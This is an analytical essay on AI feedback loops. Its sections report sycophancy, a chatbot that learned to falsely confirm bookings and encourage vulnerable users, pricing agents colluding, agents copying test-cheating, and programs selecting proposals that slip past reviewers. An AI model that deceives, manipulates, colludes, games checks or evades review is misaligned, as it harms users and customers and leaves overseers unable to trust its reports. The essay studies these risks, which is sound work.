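Developers of language models often build this loop on purpose. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe this as reward-weighted supervised learning. It maximises

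Σ μ(y) R(y) ln π(y)

over the outputs y with a positive reward R(y), where μ(y) is the probability that the model that wrote the data produced y. With a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for the rest, this is just the log-probability of the solutions that passed. Several well-known methods, including STaR and ReST, follow the pattern.

The first small step of this training points in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current model and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Fine-tuning on the current model's correct outputs does the same thing. After many steps, the match is only approximate because the model differs from the one that generated the data. According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025), the training then raises a lower bound on the expected reward.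 The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + ln u, where u is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. The two sides are equal at u = 1, so the bound is tight at first and loosens as the model changes. Generating a fresh batch of outputs with the updated model makes it tight again.

Throwing away the failures keeps the training stable. But Le Roux and colleagues explain that the training then does less to move the model away from the data it learned from, so the model improves less before the developer has to generate a new batch.

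Rewriting a training loss as reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that training rewards effects on the world. *GFT* (2026) rewrites even ordinary fine-tuning on experts' answers this way, with a reward that depends on the expert's recorded answer, which the model cannot alter. When a person instead reads several of the model's answers and picks one, an answer can influence the choice. The loss is the same in both cases, but curation removes the data's independence from the model, which had kept the loss from rewarding influence.

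### Users whose tastes change

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay fixed, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, an output's reward measures how well its features match what users currently like. After each round, users' tastes move partway towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

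Suppose a music generator produces 55% jazz and 45% folk, and listeners' tastes start in the same proportions. In the simplest version, listeners choose from very large sets, and after each round their tastes match the latest output exactly. Jazz then has a reward advantage of 2p − 1, where p is its share of the output. If this advantage stayed at its initial 0.1, jazz would reach 75% after nine rounds. It reaches 99% instead, because listeners come to like what they hear and the advantage grows. If folk had started with 55%, folk would have reached 99%.

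Wei and colleagues prove that when a developer trains only on curated outputs, every item has a winner-takes-all equilibrium, in which the model produces only that item and users' tastes have settled on it. A system that starts close enough to one of these equilibria will converge to it, as long as no other item has the same features as the winning one.

In the music example, the loop mostly changes what listeners like. The average reward rises from 0.51 to 0.98, but the final output would score only 0.55 by the listeners' original tastes. Someone who looked only at the ratings would think the loop had succeeded and couldn't tell that tastes had changed.

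Wei and colleagues find that with enough reference data from a fixed outside source, the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. If half of the music generator's training data came from an even mix of jazz and folk, its output would return to an even balance whichever style had started ahead. If only a tenth did, either style could still end up with about 91% of the output. The sensitivity bound in the proof is very conservative. For the strength of preference in this example, the bound alone would guarantee a single equilibrium only if curated outputs made up less than 1% of the data, although any share below two-thirds is enough.

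Whoever chooses the reference data also helps determine the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues give a method for choosing a reference mix that preserves a set level of variety at the lowest cost. A developer with other aims could instead use reference data to favour jazz.

### Choosers with other motives

A company might also pay people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model drifts away from what its users want. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) show that under this kind of attack, the average reward for genuine users keeps rising if the hostile choosers tend to favour outputs that genuine users also like. If the two sets of preferences are negatively correlated, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and the reward may oscillate or stay below its maximum.

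In the compliment example, suppose the hostile choosers prefer plain answers two to one, the reverse of the genuine users' taste. If they make 30% of the choices, compliments still take over eventually. At 40%, compliments level off at four answers in five, and at 50% they level off at half. Wei and Zhang's attackers are more selective. They learn the genuine users' tastes from their own platform, then work out which limited set of choices to reverse. Adding real data to the training set is not a sufficient defence. The loop amplifies whatever the choosers favour and cannot distinguish genuine users from attackers.

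### Goblins in ChatGPT

Companies publish little about what enters their training sets, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in some detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy. Responses using Nerdy made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times higher with Nerdy than without it.

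OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as the words became more common in Nerdy answers, they became more common in answers without those instructions by nearly the same proportion.

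The company then used text from its models in supervised fine-tuning, which gave later models more mentions of goblins to imitate. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many such mentions. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

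This is close to the compliment example, with a scoring program in place of the users. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of reusing generated text from the effect of the original reward spreading to other conversations, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase came from the loop. Such a habit can also outlast its cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product, Codex.

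### A reward from users' ratings

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI normally fine-tunes a model on responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards. For this update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

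Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users in a small test had seemed to like the model. It began rolling back the update three days later. The user test might have caught the problem, but it relied on much the same preference that had helped to cause it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when such tests look good.

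### Manipulation learned from feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on ratings from other language models playing its users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had behaved well in nearly all the settings.

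In one setting, the user asked for a travel booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed temptations such as drug use as they might with a therapist, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

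Preliminary runs gave similar results with a form of expert iteration, in which a model generates outputs and is then trained to imitate the best ones. This suggests that a developer using filtered fine-tuning can teach a model to manipulate people without penalising bad answers.

Removing harmful examples from the training data had limited benefit. Williams and colleagues used another model to veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests.

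All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users also included a hint that they were gullible, although the targeting still appeared without it. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it provides little evidence of how often training on real ratings would do so.

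### Drift in style and pursuit of an outcome

Goblins and false booking confirmations both spread because something rewarded them. For goblins, the reward came from a program that scored only the text of each answer, so the style would have drifted the same way if nobody had ever read the answers.

The reward for a false confirmation depended on what the user believed. When the veto blocked the lie, training produced another behavior that avoided a bad rating. The whole loop of chatbot, users, veto and training program effectively pursued a goal.

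Sycophancy could be a verbal habit much like the goblins, as when a chatbot praises every question. But a chatbot that works out what a particular person wants to hear, and says it, is part of a system that pursues approval. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update fits both kinds of sycophancy.

An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing what an answer achieves without changing its wording. In the booking task, the experimenter could show the simulated users the error message before they rate the chatbot. A false confirmation would then earn a bad rating, and if further training made the chatbot honest about errors, the loop must have been following the ratings. To test the chatbot itself, the experimenter would freeze its weights and tell it that users can now see the error. A chatbot that claimed success only out of habit would keep doing so, whereas one that aimed at good ratings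 would admit the failure.

Williams and colleagues did not run that test, and their evidence about the model itself is mixed. Harmful behaviour often carried over from one setting to another, which suggests the model learned something more general than a list of habits. When they let a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning often supported deceiving users, supposedly for the users' own benefit. But they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A simple learned rule, such as encouraging anyone who seems dependent on the chatbot, would also produce the targeting without the model having any aim.

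### Later datasets in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design allows the observed consequences of the Predictor's answers to be included in the training data for a later Predictor. The current Predictor gains nothing from this, but the result over several training runs depends on how records get into the dataset.

Suppose the newspaper in the petrol town publishes a Predictor's forecasts and adds every weekend, with its printed forecast, to the next dataset. If the printed forecasts vary enough, the next Predictor can learn that the risk of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the printed forecast. The scaffold will then find 0.4, the forecast that comes true when printed. If the first Predictor had misjudged the drivers, the new records will correct the error. Because the dataset includes every weekend, it isn't skewed towards calm or bad ones, so the loop only restores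 accuracy, as with other retraining on unselected outcomes.

Suppose an editor deletes half of the weekends with shortages from the dataset, perhaps because readers complained about the coverage. When the paper prints a forecast of 40%, shortages occur on 40 weekends in every 100, but the dataset keeps only 20 of them alongside the 60 calm ones. A Predictor that fits the records perfectly will put the risk at 25%. The deletions halve the odds of a shortage in the records at every forecast, just as users doubled the odds of a compliment. When the scaffold searches for a forecast that seems to come true, it therefore finds one of about 16%, but the stations then run dry on 28% of weekends.

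This town has fewer shortages than before, and the false forecast in its newspaper helps keep them down. The Predictor's training did not reward calm. The Predictor matches the exact posterior for its data, so it would score perfectly on its training objective.

The rule for consequence-invariant training doesn't mention the choice of records, so it doesn't clearly forbid what the editor did. In the mathematics, that choice is an outside cause, which nothing else in the model influences. Bengio and colleagues ask for neutral data, and they say informally that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. They think selecting data so that the posterior causes a particular effect would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They don't analyse deliberate attempts. Their view seems plausible for an elaborate plot but too optimistic for a simple bias towards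 good news, since the editor needed only a dislike of complaints to introduce one.

The test that shuffles possible futures would not detect the problem either, because the shuffles don't change the past. The effects of the first Predictor's forecasts are already in the past by the time the second one trains.

Selecting records can also steer a model much more precisely than choosing among eight checkpoints. That choice provides three bits of information, while deciding separately whether to keep each of a thousand records can provide up to a thousand bits. If the editor tried several selections and kept the one whose Predictor led to the calmest weekends, the newspaper would be running an outer loop through its data. An auditor who checked only the training code would find that the code obeyed the rule.

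Scientist AI has a protection against drift in style that ordinary chatbots lack. Its dataset would record a sentence from an earlier model as something that model wrote. A Predictor trained on thousands of such records that mention goblins would learn that certain chatbots mention goblins, but this wouldn't lead it to mention them itself. This should work as long as the Predictor keeps what others wrote separate from what is true. It doesn't help with the petrol records, which are all true, because the error comes from the records that are missing.

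If the dataset also stated that half of the shortages were missing, a Predictor could double the odds of a shortage and turn 25% back into 40%. This correction would require mathematics in which the selection of records can depend on events. A simpler precaution is to fix the rule for keeping records before anyone sees the outcomes, for instance by keeping all weekend records or a random tenth of all records.

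Some records will be missing even then, because nobody observes what would have happened if the scaffold had released an answer that the guardrail blocked. Later datasets will therefore do little to correct a guardrail that overrates a danger, and may help correct one that underrates a danger, but only after the harm has occurred.

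## Markets and chains of automated systems

A company can inspect the records it feeds back into its own model, but it has much less control over feedback that passes through another company's software, as when two shops' pricing programs keep reacting to each other. Even if each program does just what its owner asked, together they may produce a result that neither owner chose. The best measurements of this come from pricing, because economists can calculate in advance what competing sellers would charge and what a monopolist would charge.

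### A pricing game between two hotels

Suppose two similar hotels stand on the same street. On a night when one charges p dollars and the other charges r, the one charging p fills

120 − p + r/2

rooms, and an extra guest costs it nothing. If both charge $80, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive price. If one owner ran both hotels, the most profitable price would be $120, the monopoly price. The table gives one hotel's profit for a night.

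| The hotel charges | Rival charges $120 | Rival charges $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $7,200 | $4,800 |
| $90 | $8,100 | $6,300 |
| $80 | $8,000 | $6,400 |

Both hotels earn more when both charge $120 than when both charge $80, but on any single night either could earn an extra $900 by dropping to $90 while its rival stays at $120. If they compete every night, the rival can retaliate by charging $80. The undercutter can then earn at most $6,400 a night instead of $7,200, so two nights of retaliation cost it $1,600. A hotel that expects this will keep its price at $120, and guests pay the monopoly price even if the owners have never spoken.

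The threat works only on a seller that cares about later profits. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse a version in which both sellers charge the competitive price permanently after either one cuts its price. If the hotels can charge only $120 or $80, a hotel that cuts its price earns $800 more tonight and $800 less on every later night. It gains overall only if it values each night's profit at less than half of the previous night's. The rival also has to notice the cut, so a seller with poor data on other sellers' prices can't make a credible threat.

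### Programs told to seek profit

In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues reported that simple programs using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, the programs cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, add that the high prices lasted only when the programs' memory, the weight they gave to future profits and their rate of experimentation were carefully set.

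Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, most recently extended in August 2026) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for the next round and set a price. Nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was also a program, and they could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

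Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both sets told the program that its top priority was to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run", and both encouraged it to explore. The cautious set also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the adventurous set suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the adventurous instructions and substantially higher with the cautious ones, which sometimes produced prices above even the monopoly level. The remark about lower prices added no new information, since programs given the cautious instructions also wrote, when asked, that undercutting sells more. In February 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.2, averaged 1.79 with the cautious instructions, about 70% of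 the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The programs' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced one program's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by an average of 0.039, roughly a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount, so the notes do influence prices. The evidence of retaliation is weaker. With the cautious instructions, a program's next price was on average only about 0.01 lower when its rival's last price was 0.10 lower. This is much gentler than the hotels' return to $80, though an average over small price movements may not show how a program would respond to a large cut.

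A person had given each of these programs the goal of seeking profit, and each did so. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) observed that no software agents yet set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. In the pricing experiments, only the joint outcome was emergent, because nobody had asked either program to cooperate with its rival, retaliate or keep prices near the monopoly level.

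Programs with the same kind of instruction can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model agents, acting as firms, decide how much of two products to make, with the aim of maximising total profit. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm settled on one product and never returned to the other, even though returning would have raised its profit in the short run. Buyers got about 73% of the benefit that competition would have given them. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, which is an ordinary reason to specialise, but the same split appeared when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

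### What keeps prices high

In later experiments, such results depended heavily on the set-up. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the adventurous instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

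Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions was the least effective, lowering prices but not always to the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the profits of overpriced sellers brought prices close to that level and removed the clear difference between the two sets of instructions. Adding an active third seller that priced at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the level expected under competition in such a market.

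Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Even there, language models could keep prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. But when the models saw only a summary of their own past profits, and every 25 rounds chose a range of prices with a probability for each, competition drove prices down towards cost.

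Most standard learning algorithms also ended up near the competitive price in this market, although some needed millions of rounds. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. An inspector who read only the instructions, or tested only the underlying model, could not have predicted which of these markets would have high prices.

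### Forecasts with a fixed pricing rule

Prices may rise even if each seller uses a forecasting tool with no goal of its own. Suppose two hotels each have a program that fits a straight line to the hotel's own past prices and room sales. A fixed rule then picks the price that would earn the most if the line were right. Neither program uses the rival's prices, retaliates for past price cuts or plans ahead.

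If the rival's price varies independently around $80, its effect averages out and the fitted line is 160 − p. The best price on that line is $80, the competitive price. If the two hotels' prices always rise and fall together, a $10 increase loses each hotel ten guests because of its own higher price but gains it five because the rival's price has risen too. The fitted line is then 120 − p/2, and the best price on it is $120. This line makes each hotel's guests look more loyal than they are because it doesn't separate out the effect of the rival's increases. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

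Baek and colleagues show how prices can start to move together without any link between the sellers. Suppose both hotels begin by trying random prices around $60. Both programs then calculate that they should charge more, so both prices rise at about the same time. The records of this shared rise make guests seem less sensitive to price, which leads to further increases. In the limiting case, with very little random variation at the start and a long run afterwards, prices climb to $120. If the hotels begin around $100, prices stay there.

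Baek and colleagues also ran simulations with ordinary amounts of noise. When both sellers started just below the competitive price, about a quarter of runs stayed near it and most of the others ended close to the monopoly price. High prices also appeared in simulations based on Greater Boston's rental market, especially when landlords had first experimented with similar rents.

The effect depends on the sellers no longer experimenting. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers who add random variation to their prices. If the variation fades too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, depending on chance. If it persists, prices return to the competitive level. Prices also return to that level if some sellers take rivals' prices into account. Those sellers earn more than the ones that don't, so a hotel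 has a reason to buy the better forecasting program, and doing so removes the bias that kept prices high.

Removing the goal from the model does not rule out a harmful joint outcome, but it changes the kind of outcome. Each hotel still seeks profit through the fixed rule, but high prices result from an error that the two forecasters share. When prices stay at $100 only because they started there, no part of the system aims for $100, and a better forecast would lower them.

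### Goals that belong to a group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack. A single termite can't build a mound, and it would be odd to say it is trying to. But if we assume that the colony is trying to build one, we can predict much of what the colony does. Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in ascribing a goal to a group only when doing so helps with prediction.

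One example of an emergent ability involves a chain of narrow tools. One program plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third works out how to make them. If someone links these programs in an automated cycle of design and testing, they might invent dangerous chemicals that none could invent alone. An example of an emergent goal involves a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each one only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they might steadily shift users' political views.

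Hammond and colleagues call collective agency among AI agents a speculative subject. In early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents, though simple robots modelled on termites have built structures without central direction. They treat collusion between pricing programs as a separate problem. They also warn that methods for finding goals inside one model may not work on a group, because the group's goal need not be stored in any member. Their warning is similar to the claim that a system can have more functional agency than any of its parts.

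Andrew Critch takes the idea further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter which participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

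In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and the rest fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, while in the original the companies stop using banks. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure works as a control loop, in which whatever slows production loses business to whatever speeds it up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explained that the roles in a market account for such outcomes better than the particular firms that fill them.

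One objection is that a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders. It would produce and trade as efficiently as its competitors, but it would have no reason to spend resources on harming its owners. Critch's stories therefore depend on another condition, such as owners who can no longer tell what their companies are doing, or harm that falls on everyone while each company's share of it is small. The stories include both, but they are fiction. Changing a story's details while keeping its ending does not show that a real economy would behave the same way. Still, Critch's claim suggests an experiment, which is to replace one participant and see whether the outcome stays the same.

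### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran many experiments in which groups of AI agents worked on programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Each task had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and an automatic check had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents' weights were the same throughout.

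The results show that tests of a single agent can miss how it behaves in a group. They don't show that predictors without goals would do the same, because these systems were agents rather than tools. They opened files, ran tests and decided what to submit. The results are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem.

When the system accepts a cheat, other agents seem to learn that cheating is allowed and how to do it. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

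Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the recent code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but to only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

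The effect of replacing an agent depended on what its replacement could see. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. The tendency mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. These agents cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for fresh agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. But when the shared record still contained an accepted cheat, most new agents that read it also cheated.

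The type of agent also mattered. An accepted cheat made cheating more common in all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The process therefore depends on having agents that will copy, though not on any particular agent. It looks more like the spread of a habit than the pursuit of a goal, since nothing in it restored cheating when the problem changed.

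### Changing one part

Calling a market an agent may be only a metaphor, because a market has no memory or plans apart from those of its members, and anyone can describe a result after the fact as what the market wanted. Critch declines to call these processes agents because the word would confuse more than it would help. For those who want a definition, Critch mentions an informal one, under which the process tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of its members. Anyone who says that a group is keeping prices high should therefore predict that high prices will return after a change to one seller.

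Keppo and colleagues made such changes one at a time, starting from a market with two sellers, both run by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One replaced by a smaller language model | 21% |
| One told to consider only immediate profit | 10% |
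| One given less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One replaced by a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One replaced by a Q-learning program with learning switched off | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Prices stayed high after the change to a smaller model, which took longer to settle and then followed the larger one. They also stayed high when a third seller joined. Most of the other changes removed at least half of the price increase. The arrangement depends on who takes part, because it needs patient sellers that can observe one another and respond in compatible ways. It is much less robust than Critch's walk to the restaurant.

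Treating the pair of pricing programs as a single agent better predicts how they respond to a brief disturbance. When one of Calvano and colleagues' programs cut its price, the other retaliated for a few rounds, and then the high price returned. This is evidence that the pair had a self-sustaining arrangement and that the high price was not just a coincidence. But an observer could predict the same recovery by assuming that each program seeks long-run profit and responds to its rival. Treating the pair as one agent therefore adds little if the observer knows both sellers' aims, though it would be more useful to a regulator who could see only the prices.

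The test gives a clearer result for ordinary competition. In Bichler and colleagues' market, a wide range of learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Prices had settled there after ten million rounds in 20 of the 21 pairings that left out UCB. If a seller switched to another of these algorithms, the price would return to about the same level in nearly every case. If costs rose, the competitive price would rise with them. The market therefore meets the definition of effective goal pursuit, although every seller would have preferred higher prices.

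This outcome is good for customers, but the same competitive pressure that produces it also drives Critch's stories. The outcome supports the more modest part of Critch's argument, that a market can keep moving towards a result none of its members wants and that replacing one member may not stop it. Critch recommends changing the rules of interaction as well as the individual systems. Garra's experiments give that advice some support, since charging sellers for the harm caused by high prices worked better than warning them. Such a charge also applies to whichever program a seller installs next.

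## Human approval between the advice and the action

The owners of the two hotels could also require their programs to ask before changing a price. Karnofsky's case for tool AI relies on this kind of check, since a tool leaves every action to a person who can refuse. But that person is also part of a feedback loop, because the advice affects their decision and the results shape the next question. The value of the check depends on how often the person rejects bad advice and whether the system selects advice that is hard to reject. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought at length about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions but had not managed to state it precisely, though experiments have since measured some of it.

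### Answers that act on the reader

The false prognosis from the 2012 debate shows that an answer can do harm even when a person makes every decision. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine answers that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide. The suicide makes the forecast come true, so anyone who later checked the machine's accuracy would find no error.

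Whether a program gives answers like this depends on how its developers score it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can give a patient with back pain any of four answers:

| Answer | Chance the patient follows it | Pain-free days gained if followed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, described honestly | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| Exercise, described as effortless | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
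| An injection, described honestly | 80% | 6 | 4.8 |
| A pill, described as a cure | 95% | 2 | 1.9 |

The program will recommend the pill if its developers reward it for getting its advice accepted, but if they reward pain-free days, it will recommend exercise and lie about the effort so that the patient is more likely to follow the advice. The expected gain from an answer is a × v, where a is the chance that the patient follows it and v is the gain from following it. A program can raise the product by raising either number.

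*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes scoring advice only by v, the result if the client accepts it. Both exercise answers then score 10, which removes the incentive to lie but doesn't reward honesty. The developers would still have to score the description for accuracy, perhaps against earlier patients' reports of how hard the exercises were.

Developers also have to be careful about how they estimate v. Suppose half of the patients are fit and would gain 14 days from exercise, while the other half are frail and would gain 6. If everyone exercises, the average gain is 10. A description that frightens off the frail patients raises the average among those who exercise to 14, although nobody is better off. A program that learned from these averages would therefore be rewarded for discouraging frail patients. It should instead estimate how much the person asking would gain,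 regardless of how likely that person is to agree.

Drexler's rule allows the false prognosis. A patient who acts on it dies, which ends the disease at no expense and earns a perfect score if only the disease and the bill count. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding perverse solutions depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment, which here has to count the patient's life. Training a predictor only on a fixed set of old medical records does not reward it for giving the false prognosis.

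### Twenty flawed proposals

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed proposals and passes the other 10%. A program that submits one flawed proposal at random will probably fail. If it drafts 20 flawed proposals and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

A program that could predict the reviewer's reactions perfectly would submit only a proposal that would pass. In 88% of cases, the reviewer would see one plausible proposal and approve it, despite being as careful as before. With five drafts, this would happen in 41% of cases.

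Selection also makes approval much weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose half of the proposals that reach the reviewer are sound, and the reviewer passes 95% of those. Without selection, an approved proposal is sound 90% of the time. If the program has selected flawed proposals that are likely to be approved, that figure falls to 52%, barely above the 50% expected with no review.

Independent errors help the program get approval, because it needs only one lapse. If one blind spot covered either all 20 proposals or none of them, the chance of a lapse would stay at 10%. In Scientist AI, independent errors helped the guardrail instead, because they made it very unlikely that the harmful plan would get the 50 underestimates in a row it needed.

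This selection happens, even if nobody designs it, whenever a program revises a rejected proposal until someone accepts it. Training on users' approval has a similar effect over many rounds. A reviewer can reduce the problem by limiting resubmissions or by asking to see drafts that the program did not choose.

### How often people catch wrong advice

Assuming a 90% reviewer is optimistic. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. The experimenters told the model which answer to argue for. In one experiment, the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model changed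 the student's mind.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the results, but they learned little from the conversations alone. But a good record also made the later falsehood more persuasive. In ordinary life, people may not see the results of advice about a career or a diet for years, and by then the results are mixed with the effects of many other things. Some political and personal questions never get a clear answer.

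Conversations persuaded students 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the answer. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's preference for a plain display, although a bare answer also gives people less to check. Jones and colleagues had told the model to persuade, and the students had little at stake, so the experiment measures how easily a model can mislead people more than how often ordinary advice misleads them.

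Advice can also mislead people when no one is trying to fool them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some could also see two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the experimenters had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Seeing the two disagree made no difference to people's decisions.

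Written explanations improved decisions in that experiment, but apparently by making people follow more advice, most of which was right, rather than by helping them spot the errors. Showing more of a system's workings can therefore improve the average result while leaving a rare bad recommendation just as likely to be approved.

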